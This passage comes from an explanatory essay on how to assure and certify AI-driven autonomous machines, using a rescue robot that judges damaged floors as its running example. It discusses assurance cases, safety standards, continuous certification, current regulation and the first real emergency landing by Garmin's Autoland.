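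Neither condition holds for the rescue robot. Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising an unsafe floor, which is why the task needs expert judgement, and the robot's software changes with each update. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers find out what a trained model can do only by testing it. They also point out that a system's owner may not control updates to a model that another company maintains. They mainly have chatbots and similar systems in mind, but a robot that relied on an outside company's vision-language model would have the same problem.

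Some aviation specialists think the difficulty is exaggerated. Aerospace America reports that a panel from NASA and industry dismissed as a myth the idea that aircraft using AI would need a whole new set of assurance methods. The panel also rejected the claim that all AI is non-deterministic, and a network with fixed weights can give the same output every time for the same input. The panel considered misleading output an old problem that engineers should handle through requirements for the whole system, and said that pilots need to understand how a system behaves but not its internal workings. This is persuasive for a network whose job engineers can specify, such as finding a runway in an image, but less so for the damaged floor, because nobody can write a complete requirement for it.

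### An assurance case for the damaged floor

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Lee and colleagues divide it into claims, which are either true or false, evidence, which establishes relevant facts, and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claims. The method is older than modern AI. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration asked makers of infusion pumps to submit assurance cases for approval.

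An assurance case can combine a measured record, a proof, a runtime monitor and human oversight, using each for the part of the claim it supports best. For the rescue robot, the main claim might be that when it approves a timber floor for a stretcher party of up to 300 kilograms and the party crosses within two minutes, the floor gives way less than once in 1,000 crossings. The fire service would need evidence for at least five sub-claims.

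| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot judges only the kinds of floor that its engineers tested | A written operating domain and a detector of unfamiliar inputs | Nobody can see which joists lie under a tiled floor |
| Floors that it approves will hold | A record of approved floors that engineers then loaded | The record contains few weak floors, and real fires may differ from the tests |
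| It never approves a floor that it believes unsafe | Model checking of its decision layer | The belief may be wrong |
| If the floor weakens, it warns the rescuers in time for them to get off | A monitor for sinking boards, and timed trials | The joists may fail without warning |
| The operator and the rescuers use its verdicts sensibly | Exercises that include a few wrong verdicts | Crews know that a training floor won't kill them |

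Certification has to rest mainly on the record of loaded floors. The 2,995 clean trials calculated earlier would support the figure of 1 in 1,000 only if the certifier accepts that the robot judges all six types of construction about equally well. The proof can rule out approvals in combinations of orders and beliefs that no floor test staged.

Writing the case down also shows how small doubts add up. If dᵢ is the chance that sub-claim i is false, the chance that all five are true is at least

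1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅).

With a 5% doubt about each part of the argument, the certifier can be only 75% sure that the whole argument is sound. To be 95% sure, she would need to reduce the average doubt to 1%. These doubts are about the argument, not about whether a particular floor will collapse, but she can't rely on the figure of 1 in 1,000 unless the argument is sound.

A second argument for the same sub-claim can reduce the doubt, provided it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if half of each argument's doubt comes from one shared assumption, such as that the force sensors work properly when hot, the chance that both are wrong is about 5.3%.

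On current evidence, a fire service could not complete this case, mainly because nobody has a record of thousands of loaded floors. It could probably complete a case for the smaller claim that the robot can choose its own footholds, because the robot can test each foothold by pressing on it.

### Where doubt enters the argument

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for a 2026 symposium on safety-critical systems, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse the causes of uncertainty in arguments like this one. They propose several extensions to conventional assurance and think that together they may go some way towards closing the gap with ordinary safety-critical systems. This implies that an assurance case for an autonomous robot is still weaker than one for a conventional machine.

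*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) identifies several sources of uncertainty. The main claim may be the wrong one. For example, engineers might have tested the damaged floor with still weights, while rescuers bounce as they walk and may stumble. The theories behind the argument may be immature, as when researchers found that sagging doesn't reliably predict collapse. The evidence may be missing or of doubtful origin, like training labels that record only fire officers' opinions.

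Confidence in a robot's judgement can also fall after certification. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking the assurance case to the robot while it operates. In its example, a wheeled robot patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. Software monitors check the assumptions behind each claim and maintain a confidence score for it. If the score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim for review. Each claim also includes an estimate of the cost of new evidence, so engineers can decide what to check first after an update.

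Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design-time part of this scheme, in which software rewrites parts of the argument when a proof's results change. Their example also shows why a case made for one robot can't simply be reused for another. At high radiation levels, their nuclear robot stops where it is and ignores its operator until someone retrieves it, which is reasonable on a concrete floor but could be fatal on burning joists.

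A monitor's confidence score must itself be backed by evidence. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a monitor for a self-parking car. It estimates how likely the car is to detect obstacles correctly, based on uncertainty about the data and the neural network and on current conditions such as fog and lighting. The paper also uses simulated journeys to learn the limits of safe operation. One learned rule classes fast driving in heavy rain as safe when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres, but as unsafe when visibility is better. This seems backwards, and an experienced driver would want it explained before anyone relied on the rule.

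### York's two methods

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), is the most detailed public guidance on building these cases. It covers only the learned component. AMLAS has six stages: defining what the component must do for safety, turning that into requirements for machine learning, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and installing it in the full system. At the end of each stage, engineers write part of the argument, following a standard pattern. If verification shows that the model misses a requirement, they change the data, the model or the requirement.

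The second stage is the hardest for expert judgement. In an example from AMLAS, a car has to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. Engineers turn this into a requirement that a tester can measure: the box the software draws around a pedestrian must never be more than 10% too large in any dimension. For the floor, engineers might require the robot to estimate how much sound timber remains in a joist to within a centimetre, but nobody has shown that such an estimate would predict whether the floor will hold.

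AMLAS also assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct, and leaves engineers to justify them elsewhere. It focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it enters service. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error, using the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in unsafe zones. Applying AMLAS takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian emergency-braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence for a single learned component.

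*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, current version July 2026) sets out York's companion method, which covers the whole machine. Engineers follow eight stages, from describing where the system will work, through finding hazardous situations and designing against them, to verifying the result. In one step they must analyse the system's decisions, so they have to consider what happens if the robot chooses wrongly even when every part works.

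SACE divides the main claim in two, so engineers must argue separately that the system is safe inside its operating domain and that it remains safe if it ends up outside. The second argument needs evidence that the robot can recognise the boundary, cross it safely in both directions, and minimise risk while beyond it. This requirement is useful for the burnt house because it would show engineers who had planned only for stopping that they had no strategy for a robot already halfway across the room.

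The SACE guidance doesn't define how safe a robot must be. It assumes that an acceptable definition already exists and explains why finding one is difficult. People may tolerate less risk from a machine than from a person doing the same job, and autonomy can add new risks while removing old ones. SACE also covers only the work engineers do before deployment, so a fire service would need other procedures for monitoring the robot in use.

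### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

Safety engineers used to concentrate on faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault. A working thermal camera can show a tiled floor as cool while the joists beneath it are burning. The standard uses the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance that exposes such a weakness. It requires engineers to look for these conditions, reduce the risk by improving the system or restricting its use, and then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

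ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones by methods such as guided simulation. They hope to shrink both groups, but they can't count the scenarios they haven't found, so the standard also requires a plan for monitoring vehicles in service.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case. It lists many topics that the case must address, including unwritten jobs that a human driver would have done. It also requires an independent assessment, and measurements during operation that could show the safety argument is wrong. Its main author was Philip Koopman, the critic of Waymo's safety claims quoted earlier.

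UL 4600 doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a pass mark, so it can be adapted to a rescue robot, which it wasn't written for. But this also means two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same 500 burnt floors are enough evidence to certify the robot.

### Whether the argument only finds what it seeks

Critics object that people who write an assurance case are arguing for a conclusion they already want. The 2018 study of practitioners lists this confirmation bias among four criticisms of the method. The other three are that assurance cases come with too little guidance on building a good argument, depend on a strong regulatory culture, and fail to capture uncertainty.

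In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for so long, and that they had missed the dangers it should have revealed.

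One reply is to include doubts formally in the case. The 2026 paper on understanding describes a method, Assurance 2.0, that uses defeaters, which are specific reasons an argument might fail. For the robot, a defeater might be that all the test floors burned for less than ten minutes. The engineers must answer it with evidence or leave it in the case where the certifier can see it.

Assurance 2.0 also uses confirmation theory, which measures how strongly evidence favours a claim over its alternatives. Suppose a competent robot judges 95% of floors correctly, sound or weak. It has about a 60% chance of approving all ten floors in a test where every floor is sound (0.95¹⁰). A useless robot that approves every floor would always pass this test, so a pass is slightly better evidence for the useless robot than for the competent one. If all ten floors are weak, the competent robot again has about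 a 60% chance of judging them all correctly, and the useless one has no chance. An engineer who only wanted a successful demonstration might choose the sound floors.

These replies are good, but they rely on someone wanting to find the flaws. A team with a deadline can write weak defeaters and refute them all. Independent assessment helps if the assessors can order new tests as well as read the documents. A fire service could give a second team of engineers a dozen floors to test the robot on and pay them a bonus for each one it misjudges.

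### Maturity levels and lifelong certification

Some researchers would replace a single yes-or-no decision with a scale. *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating machines that act in the physical world by how strong the evidence for them is. A full assessment would have 42 parts, covering seven characteristics of trustworthy AI listed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, such as safety and reliability, at each of six stages from requirements to monitoring. The paper gives five possible levels for robustness as an illustration.

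| Level | Evidence required | What it might mean for the rescue robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few tests and informal claims | A demonstration on two burnt floors |
| 2 | Documented tests that cover the known operating conditions | A planned series of floors for each type of construction |
| 3 | Measurements that guide the choice of tests, and numerical limits on performance | Extra tests where the robot is least certain, with a failure rate for each type |
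| 4 | Statistical guarantees across the operating domain, with monitoring in use | A calibrated threshold for asking for help |
| 5 | Proofs about components that together guarantee how the whole system behaves | A proof that it never sends anyone onto a floor that will fail |

The scale gives developers a clear next step, but it measures the quality of the evidence more than the quality of the robot. Engineers could test a robot thoroughly, find that it misjudges three floors in ten, and still meet the description of level 3. The top level may also be unachievable for tasks that depend on judgement. For example, a proof about the floor would need an accurate model of the fire beneath it.

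Darling and colleagues are trying out the idea on a system that detects drones near places such as airports and has to balance missed drones against false alarms. They run several neural networks on the same images and treat disagreement between the networks as a sign of uncertainty. They then generate artificial images similar to those that caused the most disagreement, retrain the networks and measure again.

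Darling and colleagues' preliminary finding is that the system is more likely to be wrong when it is uncertain. The method needs this to be true, but several networks can still agree on a wrong answer if they all learned from the same data. The researchers say they don't yet know how much uncertainty should trigger an alert, or how to turn "high uncertainty in forested terrain at dusk" into a score. They also worry that a scale could encourage developers to tick boxes.

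Another proposal would make certification continuous. *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy, 2026) describes a project led by the University of Texas at Austin that treats a certificate as a list of permitted uses, which regulators and developers revise as evidence accumulates. The researchers compare this with clinical trials, in which doctors give a new drug to a few patients before many. They plan to explore the idea in several settings, including firefighting on ships, where conditions change quickly and failures can be severe.

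A fire service could begin by letting the robot warn people off floors but not approve any floor as safe. A wrong warning could still deprive a casualty of a usable route, but it would not send anyone onto a floor that collapses. If the robot approved 59 floors in tests and all of them held when loaded, the service could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 20 approved floors would collapse. It would need 299 approvals without a failure to have the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 would collapse. It might then permit approvals for a single rescuer, if the test loads had been at least as heavy as one, and later for a stretcher party.

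The comparison with clinical trials is imperfect because engineers will update the robot, whereas a drug's formula stays the same from the first trial to the last. After each update, the service would have to decide which of the robot's earlier permissions still applied. It would also have to be willing to withdraw a permission even when crews had come to depend on the robot.

### What the law asks for

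Regulators are at different stages and describe good judgement differently. The table shows the position in late 2026 of the European Union's rules on aviation, machinery and AI, and of the United Nations and British rules on road vehicles.

| Rules | In force | Draft or not yet applicable | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation | General certification rules for aircraft | Proposed specifications for trustworthy AI | Requirements for each function |
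| UN road vehicles | Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping | A broader regulation on automated driving | A competent and careful human driver |
| British road vehicles | The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, in part | The full authorisation scheme, planned for the second half of 2027 | Careful and competent human drivers |
| EU machinery | The Machinery Directive of 2006 | Regulation 2023/1230, from 20 January 2027 | Staying within a defined task and space |
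| EU high-risk AI | The AI Act, but not its high-risk duties | High-risk duties, from December 2027 and August 2028 | Appropriate accuracy and effective human oversight |

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) still described the first as a proposal.

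More independent machines are further from being regulated. A draft concept paper from EASA explores Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the responsible person may be elsewhere or absent. By analogy, a rescue robot that described a floor for its operator to judge would be at Level 1, while one that led people across it on its own judgement would be closer to Level 3.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, have been developing a joint standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 and ED-324. It sets out a process for developing and documenting learned components. Such a standard has no legal force until a regulator accepts it as a way of meeting the rules, and following a good process doesn't by itself show that a machine judges as well as a pilot. Regulators have also differed over assurance cases. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled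 and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report that calls them the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems, but finds no explicit mention of them in EASA's guidance at that time.

Road rules come closest to setting a standard of judgement. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Koopman prefers this benchmark, which is stricter than the average driver used in Waymo's comparisons. But nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers, so regulators have to decide how such a driver would behave.

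Guidance in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that drive themselves on motorways, compares the automated car with a model human driver. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a car cutting in as a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, at up to 0.774 times the acceleration due to gravity. At 60 kilometres per hour, she travels about 19 metres before she brakes and at least 18 more before she stops. If she could have avoided the collision, the automated car should avoid it too. A tester can check this precisely, but it reduces competence to reaction time and braking force, and leaves out judgements such as working out that a pedestrian who has disappeared from view may be under the car.

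The EU's machinery rules set limits on the machine instead of comparing it with a person. Under the new regulation, a machine whose behaviour evolves through learning must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and an independent body must assess any safety function that uses machine learning. These rules suit a robot arm in a factory. They would help to stop the rescue robot from injuring someone with one of its legs, but they don't set a standard for its judgement of whether a floor is safe.

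The AI Act's high-risk requirements include risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to override it, and its provider must help them stay aware of automation bias. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also influences aviation. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* presents the agency's work on trustworthy AI as a response to these requirements.

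### An autopilot for emergencies

Regulators have already certified Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that takes over a small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can switch it on with a button, or it can activate itself. It then chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops the aircraft, announcing its actions over the radio. According to King Air Magazine, it won a major American aviation award for 2020 as the first certified system of its kind.

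Autoland makes real decisions, because the nearest airport may have a short runway or bad weather, but its designers limited them tightly. It chooses from a database of airports with a long enough runway and a suitable satellite-guided approach, and compares them on data it can measure or receive, such as distance, fuel, terrain and wind. It doesn't have to judge from subtle signs whether a pilot is fit to fly. If it activates by mistake, a pilot who is well can switch it off.

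Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air B200 at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the US Federal Aviation Administration as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and the system had activated. The plane was carrying two pilots and no passengers.

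FLYING's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that Autoland activated automatically after a loss of cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. There was some confusion at first, but both pilots were conscious and chose to monitor the system rather than switch it off, because the flying conditions were complex. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* adds that they had put on oxygen masks. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that Garmin confirmed the activation and the successful landing. The aircraft's operator thanked the pilots for their "exceptional judgment".

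The landing is encouraging, but it tested Autoland's judgement only mildly. According to heise online, the aircraft was already flying from Aspen to the airport the system chose. One success in one attempt is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%, by the same 95% interval as before. Autoland's certification had to rest on the tests and analysis done beforehand.

That case is easier to make than the rescue robot's because, if the only pilot is unconscious and no passenger can fly, the aircraft will almost certainly crash without the machine. Even a system that landed safely nine times in ten would save most of the people on board. A one-in-ten chance of crashing would have made the same system unacceptable in Colorado, where two conscious pilots could have flown the aircraft themselves.

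A fire service could similarly let its robot approve a floor only when no experienced officer can assess it and no other route is left. The certifier could then accept a failure rate higher than 1 in 1,000, since the casualty would otherwise die. But the rescuers, unlike the casualty, can stay outside, so they would also have to be willing to accept that rate for themselves.
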